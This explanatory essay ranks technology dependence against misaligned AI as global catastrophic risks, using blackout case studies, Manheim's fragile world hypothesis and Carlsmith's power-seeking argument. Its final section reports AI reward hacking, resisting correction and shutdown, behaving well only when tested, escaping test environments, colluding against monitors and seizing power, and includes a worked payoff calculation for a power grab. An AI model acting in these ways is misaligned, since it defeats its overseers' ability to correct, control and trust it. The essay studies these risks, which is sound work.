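# Technology Dependence and Misaligned AI as Catastrophic Risks: How Should They Be Ranked?

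## What is being compared, and what a ranking means

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill people, or wreck their lives, on a worldwide scale. Familiar examples are asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technology dependence does not fit easily among them because it is a condition, in which people get food, water, heat, money and medicine through technical systems that they could not replace. It does harm only when those systems stop. Whether it belongs among the main catastrophic risks, and how it ranks against misaligned AI, depends partly on facts about power grids and AI systems, and partly on what each term covers and what it means to rank one risk above another.

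### One household's day without electricity

Late on Saturday, 5 December 2015, a flooding river threatened the main electricity substation in Lancaster, a city in north-west England. The network company, the police and the fire service decided to switch it off before the water could wreck it, and 60,987 customers lost power. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Living without electricity* (2016) records what people there could no longer do. The family described below is invented, but its troubles are ones the Academy found in Lancaster that weekend.

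The family lives on an upper floor of a new block in the city center. Within about an hour their mobile phones lose signal, because the transmitters run on mains power with little or no battery backup. The broadband router and cordless phone have also stopped working. On Sunday morning the flat is cold, because the gas boiler needs an electric pump to move hot water round the radiators. The cooker is electric, so nobody has a hot drink. The taps are dry and the toilet will not flush, because the block uses electric pumps to lift water to the higher floors. The grandmother's home dialysis machine needs mains power, so her son takes her down the stairs and to the hospital. He cannot buy fuel on the way back, because filling stations pump it with electricity. The only grocery store open has brought in a generator, but it accepts only cash because its card terminals need the internet. By Monday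 morning the food in the freezer has thawed.

The family was just as dependent on the Friday before the outage, when every light worked. Technology dependence is reliance on technical systems for essentials such as food, water, heat, money and medicine, with no working substitute at the needed scale. An outage is an event during which power is lost or reduced. *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, an entry in the terminology of the UN disaster risk office (UNDRR), covers brief faults, brownouts, full blackouts and the rolling cuts that operators impose to prevent something worse. Dependence exists before any of these events and continues after power is restored.

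A substitute has to work when the main system fails. Lancaster University had a 2-megawatt wind turbine and a heat and power plant of the same size. There was plenty of wind during the storm, but both shut down with the grid because the campus network was not built to run on its own. A substitute also has to be large enough. Engineers brought 75 big diesel generators to Lancaster, some from as far away as Northern Ireland, and reconnected 22,000 customers on the Sunday. The Academy thought that if another town had needed those generators a couple of days earlier, many people would probably have waited three or four days for any power.

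If a whole country lost power, no town could get help from a neighbor that still had it. The UK Chief Medical Officers' *Water and sanitation* (2025) contains radio scripts for a power failure across all of Great Britain, which the officers consider very unlikely. Such a failure could cut off phones, internet, water, sewage treatment, fuel, gas and electronic payments at the same time. The officers would advise each household to count the drinkable fluids in the home, aim for two liters per person per day, and collect excrement in plastic bags.

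Many services fail together because each depends on others. In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, a study for the German parliament, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) described the supply of goods and services as a closely linked network of energy, communications, transport and health care. A cascading failure is one that spreads from one system to others that depend on it. It can spread in both directions. Jehn's *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, a summary of the book-length version of the German study, points out that phone networks need the power grid, and grid operators need communications to run and restart the grid.

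### Dependence without fragility, and the reverse

Fragility is a system's tendency to lose its function when a shock hits it, especially one that its designers did not plan for. It often accompanies dependence, but a system can have one without the other. Lancaster's hospital could do very little without electricity, yet it had twice the generating capacity it could use and storage for 14 days of fuel, so its own supply held even as people with nowhere else to go filled the building. The city's bus depot had a more fragile supply but depended on electricity less. Its electric fuel pumps stopped at once, and the staff refueled the buses with old hand pumps it had kept.

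The same holds for societies. A farming district where the power fails every week has a fragile grid, but it depends little on that grid if its people cook on wood and draw water by hand. A rich country with no wood stoves depends heavily on its grid, however sturdy the grid is. Governments can also deliberately maintain a substitute. Most of Germany's water supply would stop soon after the power did, but the country maintains 5,200 emergency wells, built in case of a Soviet attack. According to Jehn, they could provide an average of 15 liters per person per day, which is about a tenth of normal use and enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing.

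A system can be fragile despite a long record of good service. Britain had enjoyed reliable electricity for more than half a century before the Lancaster flood, but the high-voltage cables for every part of the city met at one site beside the river. The city kept that arrangement when its old power station was demolished in the mid-1970s. By then the last major flood was decades in the past and, the Academy presumes, nobody saw flooding as a significant risk. The flow in December 2015 was the highest ever recorded in an English river. Similarly, in Berlin in January 2026, arson at a single cable bridge cut off power to around 45,000 households, more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis from the Warsaw research center OSW. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reported that many residents spent more than four days without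 power and heating in freezing weather, in the city's longest outage since the Second World War.

Reliability may even deepen dependence, because people stop keeping alternatives. During the power cut in Lancaster, most old wired telephones still worked, powered by batteries at the exchange. A local FM radio station became the main source of news for those who could find a battery radio. The UK Energy Research Centre warned in a review that communication in an outage may become harder as people give up copper phone lines and analogue radios.

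Kyiv residents have improvised ways to cope with constant power cuts, but they still depend on electricity. Harasym (2026), in *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, reported a reader survey in which two-thirds of 170 residents had gone more than 12 hours at a stretch without power in the previous week. (Anyone could answer, so the worst-hit may be over-represented.) One woman, whom The Independent's *Freezing and in the dark, Kyiv residents are stranded in tower blocks* describes, warms a single room with candles set under stacked bricks and saves a power bank for her electric blanket. Another, in The Kyiv Independent's *'We are all used to this'* (2026), heats her flat to barely 13°C with a gas stove, which leaves mold on the walls. These residents show some resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to absorb a shock, keep its essential functions and recover. But the woman with the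 bricks has severe arthritis and lives on the 19th floor, and she cannot improvise a replacement for the elevator.

### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. This can happen because developers train modern systems rather than programming their goals directly. Training works in large part by rewarding behavior that scores well on some measure, and the measure can fail to capture what the developers care about. For example, a system that is rewarded whenever a test reports success may learn to tamper with the test. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a catastrophe would require a system capable enough to act on its unintended goal in the world despite people's efforts to stop it.

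Two related problems fall outside the definition. If a criminal directs an obedient AI to attack a power grid, the AI is doing what its user intended, so the problem is misuse. If an AI service goes offline and a hospital cannot treat patients without it, the problem is technology dependence, whatever the AI's goals are.

Misaligned AI and technology dependence are also different sorts of thing. Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard, the event or process that directly starts the harm, from a vulnerability, the property of a society that determines how much harm a hazard does. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) classes advanced AI as a hazard and reliance on advanced technology as a vulnerability. The two can't be compared directly, just as a spark can't be compared with a dry forest. To estimate a probability and a death toll for dependence,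 one has to pair it with a specific failure. The failure that matters at this scale is loss of industry, meaning a long-lasting failure of electricity, and of the production and transport that need it, over a large region or the whole world. The failures in Lancaster and Berlin were far less severe.

### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that causes loss of life on a global scale. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today, as a reference point rather than a strict threshold. The Black Death may have killed that large a share of the world's population, while the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 3 to 6%.

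An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A disaster can kill a very large number of people without being existential. The Black Death, for example, was not existential because the societies it struck recovered. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed few people. Deciding which futures are bad enough to count alongside extinction requires a value judgment, and Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" for this reason. Anyone who ranks risks by their chance of permanent loss has already made that judgment, even if they don't realize it.

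### Four measures of rank

"The greater risk" can mean at least four things. The simplest is the probability that the event happens before a certain date, such as 2050 or a century from now. This measure ignores how bad the event would be. A second measure, expected deaths, accounts for severity by multiplying the probability by the number of people who would die, so a 1% chance of a million deaths counts the same as 10,000 certain deaths.

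The chance of permanent loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the probability that it would be an existential catastrophe if it happened. Unlike expected deaths, this measure takes humanity's long-term future into account. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would cause only 80 million fewer deaths than one that killed everybody, but its survivors might rebuild, and their descendants might go on for a very long time.

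Finally, risks can be ranked by how much one more dollar spent on prevention would reduce them. A large risk can rank low on this measure if others have already paid for the cheap and effective work, or if nobody knows what to do about it.

Which of two risks ranks higher can depend on the measure used. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within a century | 10% | 3% |
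| Deaths if it happens | 1 billion | 8 billion |
| Share of cases that are permanent | 1% | 100% |
| Money already spent on prevention | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected deaths | 100 million | 240 million |
| Chance of permanent loss | 0.1% | 3% |
| Chance of permanent loss per dollar already spent | 1 in 1 billion | 3 in 100 billion |

Risk A is more than three times as probable as risk B. B ranks higher on expected deaths, by 240 million to 100 million, and on permanent loss, by 30 to 1. If the benefit of spending another dollar on a risk is the permanent risk divided by the money already spent on it, A ranks higher by about 33 to 1.

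That last step, dividing by past spending, assumes that for both risks each doubling of the total budget cuts the permanent risk by the same fraction, so each additional dollar does less good than the one before. If this assumption fails, for instance because no amount of money would make a difference to A, then A's lead on this measure is meaningless. Even if it holds, the lead would disappear once spending on A reached about $33 million, a thirtieth of what B has received, because the next dollar would then do as much good on B. So a donor with a small sum and a government with a large one could accept every figure in the table and still divide their money differently.

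Even the ranking by probability depends on the time period. Suppose A's 10% is spread evenly over the century, while all of B's 3% falls within the next 20 years. Over those 20 years, A has only about a 2.1% chance of happening, so B is more probable.

There are four competing views of how the two risks actually rank. The first is that technology dependence is a main catastrophic risk in its own right, because a long enough failure of essential systems would kill on a global scale, whatever caused it. The second ranks misaligned AI well above it, because people could recover from a loss of industry but perhaps never from a hostile system more capable than themselves. The third is that dependence is a weakness that worsens the harm from war, pandemics, solar storms and AI, and so does not belong on the same list as those threats. The fourth is that growing reliance on AI connects the two risks,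 as societies hand AI systems work and decisions that they could not easily take back.

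## The case that technology dependence is a main catastrophic risk

People who count technology dependence as a main catastrophic risk argue that modern societies are building systems so tightly linked that some shock will eventually be enough to bring them down. They do not have to predict a particular solar storm or cyberattack. David Manheim set out this argument at length in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2020, and presented it as an addition to an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

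### From a vulnerable world to a fragile one

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, and a gray one does moderate harm or mixes harm with good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it is drawn. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks a few people would have done it, for reasons ranging from hatred to curiosity, and destroyed many cities.

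Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

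Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. A technology might carry a hidden danger that destroys its inventors by accident. It might put mass destruction within reach of small groups, as in the example of the glass and the battery. It might give a powerful state an incentive to strike first. Or it might give many people an incentive to do slight harm that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

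Manheim adds a fifth kind, in which drawing too many white and gray balls could be enough, even without a black one. Each technology may be safe and useful by itself, but new technologies rely on older ones, and the whole structure can become fragile. He compares civilization to a robot that searches a landscape for rewards. The robot could fall into a trap, which is Bostrom's worry, or dig so much that the ground caves in. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

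The word "indefinitely" makes this a weaker claim than it may seem. A constant risk of one in 10,000 per year becomes a near certainty if it continues long enough, but over a century it is only about 1%. The hypothesis could therefore be true and still pose little risk to anyone alive today. Ranking it against other risks requires knowing how fast fragility is growing and how close it is to the level at which collapse becomes likely.

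### Why systems might keep getting more fragile

Manheim begins with single systems and makes three assumptions about them. He accepts that if any of the three is false, his hypothesis fails.

He assumes that efficiency will continue to take priority over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. Stocks, spare capacity and second suppliers cost money even in years when nobody needs them, so a firm without them can usually charge less.

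He also assumes that people will not become so rich that they can afford resilience without noticing the cost. The engineer Eric Drexler has imagined a future in which resources grow far faster than demand, so that society could keep a spare of everything. But competition might use up the surplus. In a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, computer copies of human minds do most of the work, and because copying a mind is easy, their numbers and their need for resources grow without limit.

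Manheim thinks his most critical assumption is that weaknesses will stay hard to find. If engineers could foresee exactly how a system would fail, they could cheaply protect that one point instead of taking expensive general precautions. In the past, some failures have always come as a surprise. He allows that this could change, and an earlier draft of his paper suggests that computer simulation might change it.

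His main example is a farm. Even at its most efficient, farming with draft animals required a blacksmith to make plows and horseshoes, and animals to pull the plows. Losing either would eventually have stopped the work. But a horse going lame on one farm didn't affect the horses next door, and a family could often borrow what it needed from a neighbor. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialized computer chips from a handful of factories, and software on distant servers that analyzes images of the fields. If those servers went down, a corn farmer could lose the information he uses to decide where to water, or even the ability to run his computer-controlled irrigation. A dairy farmer who no longer keeps paper records might not know what feed she has or what she usually orders, and could be unable to feed her cows.

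On the first day of such an outage, the dairy farmer could check the barn in person. She would run into trouble when the feed ran low, and how bad it got would depend on whether the feed mill, the trucking company and the bank had lost the same servers. Her neighbors could do little to help, because they would have lost those servers too.

People can often make up for brittle machines, as when a shop assistant writes down an order by hand. Manheim calls the combination of people and machines a sociotechnical system, and he thinks it is usually sturdier than the machines alone. But he expects this protection to shrink as automation removes people from the process.

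### A hundred parts and their backups

A system that needs every one of its parts is less reliable than any of them. If the parts fail independently, and F₁ is the chance that the first part fails, F₂ the chance that the second does, and so on up to F_N, then the chance that at least one of them fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

Manheim gives this formula without numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a system has 100 necessary parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all of them work throughout the year is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the system has about a 63% chance of stopping at some point in the year.

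If each part has a backup that fails just as often, but independently, the system stops only when a part and its own backup both fail. The chance of that is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, for any one pair. Across 100 pairs, the chance of a stoppage falls from 63% to about 1%.

Real backups are rarely so independent. A flood may reach both the main pump and the spare, or both may run the same faulty software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. If a tenth of each part's failures also disable its backup, the chance of a stoppage rises from 1% to about 10%.

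| System | Chance of losing a given part and any backup | Chance that the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 parts, no backups | 1% | 63% |
| 100 parts, independent backups | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 parts, independent backups | 0.01% | 10% |
| 100 parts, a tenth of failures shared with the backup | 0.11% | 10% |

Having parts share a tenth of their failures is as harmful as making the system ten times larger. So an engineer assessing whether a complicated system is dangerous should worry less about how many parts it has than about what they have in common.

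Shared causes also affect how much fails at once. In the system with 100 independent parts and no backups, a bad year usually means that one or two parts are out, and the rest can help with the repair. If all 100 parts instead depended on the same thing, and it had a 1% chance of failing each year, the system would stop in only one year out of 100 rather than 63, but every part would be out at once. Manheim recognizes that his argument depends heavily on shared causes. Without them, he writes, several large failures at the same time would be vanishingly unlikely, and complete collapse would require failures to become more correlated or larger.

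Shared causes can be hard to see. Carmakers bought metallic paint from various suppliers to protect themselves against shortages. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, they discovered that all of those suppliers relied on it. According to research Manheim cites, 12 to 13% of the direct suppliers of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms relied on the same suppliers further back. Products can share a weakness even when no supplier links them. The security flaw known as Spectre affected processors across the industry because their designers had all used the same technique for guessing which instructions a program would need next.

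The pigment factory is evidence that firms can overlook a shared dependence, but a shortage of metallic paint doesn't endanger lives. Losing a shared component could be catastrophic only if people needed it to eat, drink or keep warm.

An attacker can deliberately use a shared flaw to make many systems fail at once. In *A Rubicon*, an essay on national security, the computer security specialist Dan Geer distinguishes random faults from deliberate attacks. A second copy of a machine protects against wear, because the two are unlikely to wear out on the same day, but not against an intruder, who can get into both the same way. Protection against attack requires a backup that works differently. After a worldwide computer outage in July 2024, Geer (2024) made the same point in *It Is Time to Act* about large numbers of identical devices, which he thought offered no protection.

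Paper is one such backup. In 2002, all the computers went down at Beth Israel, a Harvard teaching hospital. Geer recounts in ACM Queue that the staff went back to manual methods, relying on colleagues old enough to have used them before. Writing for the computing association USENIX, he argued for preserving manual methods because they do not fail for the same reasons as the internet. He would also keep cash, which Lancaster's shoppers needed during the blackout.

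Geer argues more broadly that dependence is the source of risk. If a shop depends on a bank and the bank depends on a software company, the shop bears the software company's risks, even if the shopkeeper has never heard of the company. In *A Rubicon* he treats it as a matter of logic that total risk rises with total dependence. But he has also argued that nobody can estimate how much society depends on the internet, which makes the claim very hard to test. The claim is also too simple, because good protection can offset dependence, as it did at Lancaster's hospital.

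### What would turn a failure into a collapse

Most failures end when somebody repairs them. Manheim thinks a collapse requires three more conditions. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems. Failures must be rare enough for a great deal of complexity to build up between them. Failures must also either spread from one system to the next or hit many at once.

Going back to older technology is hard because people throw away old equipment, and old skills disappear when the workers who have them leave. Even software can be difficult to restore. An old program may not run on a new operating system, an old operating system may not run on new hardware, and manufacturers scrapped the production lines for the old hardware long ago. In the earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, Manheim (2018) imagines two internet protocols that have each come to need the other to start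 up. They work as long as the network never stops completely. If it did, engineers would have to mail an older version of the software to every site, which would be possible only if the postal service could operate without the network.

Less intuitively, the risk also depends on failures being rare. The draft calls this problem "complexity overhang". When something small breaks, people look for the cause, find other weaknesses and get money to fix them. If firms spend just enough to prevent most of these small failures, they lose the warnings but keep adding complexity. Manheim suggests that by the time something does break, engineers may have built four or five steps past the last point where they could have turned back. Geer described a similar loop in a 2012 talk, reproduced in the blog post *Cloud and Moral Engineering* (2012). As the time between failures grows, people assume the system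 is safe and depend on it even more.

If failures become ten times rarer, society is worse off on average only if each one does more than ten times as much damage. This could happen, especially if long failures outlast food stocks and short ones do not. But neither Manheim nor Geer offers data showing that it is happening, so it doesn't follow that people should want more blackouts.

### How failures spread

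In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations. Complexity lets minor faults interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that operators have no time to step in. A university is complex too, but its parts are loosely connected, so there is usually time to correct a mistake in one department. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He also doubted that safety devices could always solve the problem, since each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

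Perrow mostly studied individual plants, ships and aircraft. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) examines what can happen when one whole network depends on another. In its example, each computer in one network needs electricity from one power station in the other, and each station needs one computer to control it.

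In the model, some stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them stop. These losses break both networks into fragments. Any station or computer cut off from the main body of its own network also stops, and so does its partner in the other network. This fragments the networks further, and the damage passes back and forth between them until it dies out or destroys both.

Suppose the links within each network are random and each station has four on average. On its own, the power network would keep a connected core until it had lost three-quarters of its stations, and the core would shrink gradually to nothing. The pair of interdependent networks collapses after only about 39% of the stations are lost. (In general, the share of stations that has to survive is 1 divided by the average number of links for a single network, and 2.4554 divided by that number for the pair.) The pair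 also collapses suddenly, going from about 31% of the stations and computers still working together just before the threshold to practically none just after it.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a feature that protects a single network can weaken networks that depend on each other. A single network survives random failures better when a few stations have many links. But when each station needs a computer, a well-connected station may depend on a poorly connected computer, which fails early and shuts the station down.

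Something similar happened on a real grid in Italy's 2003 blackout. The loss of power disrupted communications and transport, and those disruptions sped up the grid's failure. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, who give this example in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), caution that physicists' models of this kind are simplifications, useful for showing how a collapse might work but not for predicting what a particular grid will do.

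More realistic models can even reverse the result. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) points out that when a power line fails, electricity takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away, so failures do not simply pass from neighbor to neighbor. Communications can stop this by letting operators see the overload and quickly cut supply or demand in the right places. The simpler model leaves out this benefit.

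To test how much it matters, Korkali and colleagues used data on the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, and added a communication network with a similar layout. They knocked out 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many of the rest had a link to the communication network. In the simple model, more links always made the system weaker. They then tried three versions with realistic flows of electricity. In the first, reliable batteries kept communications working throughout. In the second, communications failed more often where more customers had lost power. In both, the grid was most robust when every node had a link. More links made things worse only in the third version, where the loss of communications immediately shut down the local power equipment. They considered that version extreme and contrary to the way engineers design such systems.

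So interdependence becomes dangerous when the loss of one system immediately disables another, which engineers can often prevent. However, batteries that last through a fast-moving cascade may be empty a few days later, when crews need communications to restart a grid. The Polish model covers how a blackout spreads but not its duration, which matters most for a catastrophe.

### Why firms do not buy enough resilience

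Even if engineers know how to limit these dangers, Manheim argues that companies will pay for some protection but not enough, because resilience is what economists call a public good, something that benefits everybody, including people who have not paid for it.

In an invented example, a company is worth $100 million, and its failure would cost other people a further $900 million. It has a 1% chance of failing each year and could remove that risk by spending $3 million a year. Society as a whole would benefit from the spending, which would prevent an average loss of $10 million a year. But the owners cannot lose more than the $100 million the company is worth, so the protection would save them only $1 million a year on average, less than they would pay for it. They could understand the risk perfectly and still decide not to pay, leaving everyone else exposed.

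Manheim compares this to pollution, and to Bostrom's example of global warming, in which many people each do a little harm. They are similar enough that the fragile world could be counted under Bostrom's fourth kind of vulnerability instead of as a fifth. The main difference is that the harm is so hard to see. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but no instrument measures how many companies rely on the same pigment factory.

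Fragility also calls for different remedies. Bostrom considers much more intensive policing and surveillance, which might stop a terrorist with a terrible weapon but would do nothing about fragility, because the people who cause it are running ordinary businesses. Manheim thinks effective global governance and limits on technological development could plausibly help. He also wants research funders to invest in technologies that make systems more resilient, and to consider how other technologies might fail before funding them.

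### Engineers, markets and better technology

Complicated systems are not always fragile. Large computer networks keep running even though individual computers often fail, because engineers store data in several places and give it more than one route. Manheim agrees, but argues that these networks are resilient only because people planned for it, and only against the faults they expected. Companies also try to meet their reliability targets with as few backups as possible, which leaves little in reserve for unexpected faults.

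He contrasts this with an ecosystem, where several species do overlapping jobs and a disease that kills one may spare the others. Programmers instead learn to replace duplicate pieces of code with a single piece that the whole program uses. This makes the program easier to maintain and probably reduces the number of bugs, but any bug that remains in the shared piece is present everywhere that piece is used.

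His reply works better for software than for physical supplies. A program that checks for one kind of error may be no use against another, but stored fuel, food and cash, and wells with hand pumps, are useful whatever has cut off the electricity. A government can therefore prepare for many of the effects of a long failure without foreseeing its cause. This weakens the assumption that societies must find their vulnerabilities before they can protect themselves, although somebody still has to pay for the supplies.

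Markets also offer protection, because when one supplier fails, customers can go to another, and higher prices encourage others to produce more. Manheim answers that markets are becoming more concentrated, as firms seeking the lowest price end up with the same provider. He points to 2007, when large banks with many lines of business turned out to have spread risk through the financial system instead of containing it. Geer thinks markets for widely used products tend to shrink to three general suppliers, which may all rely on the same specialists without realizing they share a risk.

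Substitution works well for most shortages, including many serious ones, and even concentrated markets can often manage it. A carmaker that runs out of pigment can phone another supplier, transfer money and have the goods delivered. But substitution would be of little use in a loss of industry, because markets need electricity, communications and transport to work. If all three had failed, the carmaker could not contact a new supplier, pay for the pigment or receive it.

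Finally, some technologies make systems both cheaper to run and harder to break. Manheim mentions computing that spreads work over many machines and keeps running when some fail, and says programmers may be able to prove mathematically that certain software is free of particular flaws. He believes that most new technologies make systems easier to break, though he accepts that enough good ones could shift the balance. This is his judgment, since he doesn't count the technologies on each side. A few successes would not refute him, because he needs the trend toward fragility to continue in only one critical system. But the details of a design can matter as much as the technology, as with the Lancaster wind turbine that shut down along with the grid.

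Manheim writes that the risk is "likely not yet critical". He calls its importance and likelihood compared with other risks a key question but doesn't answer it. He asks people to recognize the danger and take low-cost steps to reduce it. In the 2018 draft, he doubted that complexity overhang would be enough to cause extinction, because some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-complete loss of food supplies. He did fear that fighting over what remained would make the collapse worse. His argument is a good reason to count fragility among catastrophic risks, but not to rank it near the top.

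### What this view requires to be true

Technology dependence is one of the main catastrophic risks only if modern systems are fragile and their failure could reach a large part of the world. Power grids on different continents are mostly not directly connected, so either one shock would have to hit many of them, or the damage would have to spread through something they share, such as software or the supply of spare parts.

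The failure would also have to outlast stocks of food, fuel and equipment, and people would have to be unable to set up simpler substitutes before the stocks ran out. Such a failure would need to have a substantial probability of happening within the next few decades or the next century, because a collapse that is certain to happen "eventually" cannot be compared with a danger people may face by 2050.

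The hardest requirement to meet is that the danger must come from dependence itself and not mainly from one hazard. If nearly all of the chance of a long global failure came from nuclear war, for example, preventing such a war would remove nearly all of the risk, and dependence would only help explain why the war would kill so many people. Dependence is a main risk in its own right only if many unrelated shocks, including some nobody has thought of, could each cause the same long failure.

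## The case that misaligned AI ranks above technology dependence

People who rank misaligned AI well above technology dependence can accept that a long loss of industry would kill a great many people, because their case rests mainly on what would happen afterwards. A dead power grid doesn't resist repair, but a capable AI system with an unintended goal might have a reason to stop people from correcting it. If it succeeded, they might never regain control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke this argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and has since revised parts of it.

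### From capable systems to a permanent loss of control

The premises concern what will happen by 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
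4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

These systems only have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also have to make plans and know enough about the world to predict what more money or computing power would let them do. They don't have to be conscious or hate anybody for the argument to hold.

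People will want such systems because planning is useful. Helping a company grow over the next five years requires it, though translating a document may not. In 2021 Carlsmith thought it possible that planning systems would not matter much. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, he judged that existing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) already met many of his conditions on planning and motivation.

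Training can give a system an unintended goal in more than one way. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects several examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one, developers mistakenly rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had done well in training, but researchers could not tell from that whether it was after the keys or the open chests.

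A wrong goal becomes more dangerous if the system can work out that power would help achieve it. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for curing cancer, winning at chess and almost anything else, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system can't pursue its goal after it has been switched off, so it may also have a reason to avoid correction and to behave well when people test it.

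Few companies would knowingly release a system like that. Carlsmith worries more about systems that behave well enough to be worth using and seek power only when they have a good chance of getting it. He also describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a test environment before anyone has decided to release it.

The outcome could be permanent because a system that found power useful would have the same reasons to keep it. But permanence needs separate evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Permanent disempowerment requires only that people lose every realistic way of regaining influence over their future, which could happen even if they survived and lived in comfort.

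Because each premise depends on the earlier ones, their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 26% chance. At 50% each, it would be under 2%. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

### When would an AI gain from seizing power?

The weakest part of the argument may be the inference from "power would help" to "the system will take it". Most people seek some power, but very few try to rule the world. Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful for many goals. He writes that money would help with many of his own, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

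An AI system could likewise have a slightly wrong goal and still leave people in charge. Thorstad imagines one that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but pose little threat to civilization. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to place far too little value on people keeping control, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything they would lose. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems about power-seeking show that such systems are likely.

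Carlsmith has moved partly in the same direction. In the 2025 essay he admits that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence, and he calls the argument that AI systems will have sufficient incentives to seize power "much less clear" than the argument that they will be able to plan. He suggests comparing a system's best way of seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the system would value the power, how strongly it objects to what seizing power would require, how bad failure would be, and how good the alternative is.

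Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose an AI system rates its ordinary work at 50, a successful seizure of power at 100 and a failed one at −100, and deducts 20 for the harm and deception involved. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth:

100p − 100(1 − p) − 20 = 200p − 120

This is more than 50 only if p is above 85%. If p is 50%, the attempt is worth −20, so the system does better by continuing its job.

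Now suppose the system is so powerful that it is sure to succeed, and has so many ways to seize power that it can find one it does not object to. The attempt is then worth the full 100, so the system prefers it even to ordinary work it rates at 99. Much of the older literature assumed a situation like this, in which one AI system has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of civilization. Without that advantage, a slight preference for power may not be enough, because the choice also depends on the system's chance of success and its objections to the available methods. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have tended to neglect these details.

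The example also suggests that developers can reduce the danger by changing what a system values or by limiting what it can do. Neither measure has to work perfectly if together they make obedience the better choice for the system. Societies control crime similarly, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that people can keep any single AI system from becoming all-powerful, but his hope depends on other powerful AI systems helping to monitor and restrain it. People would rely on those systems too. If the systems cooperated against their users, or each independently stopped following instructions, the outlook would be dire.

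### How this differs from a failing grid

A misaligned AI system could adapt to countermeasures, unlike a storm that brings down a power line. Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents and by testing new designs before people use them. Tests are much less informative if an AI system can recognize them, because a system with a reason to pass might behave well until the test was over. If it were better at deception than the testers were at detecting it, good results would be weak evidence that it was safe.

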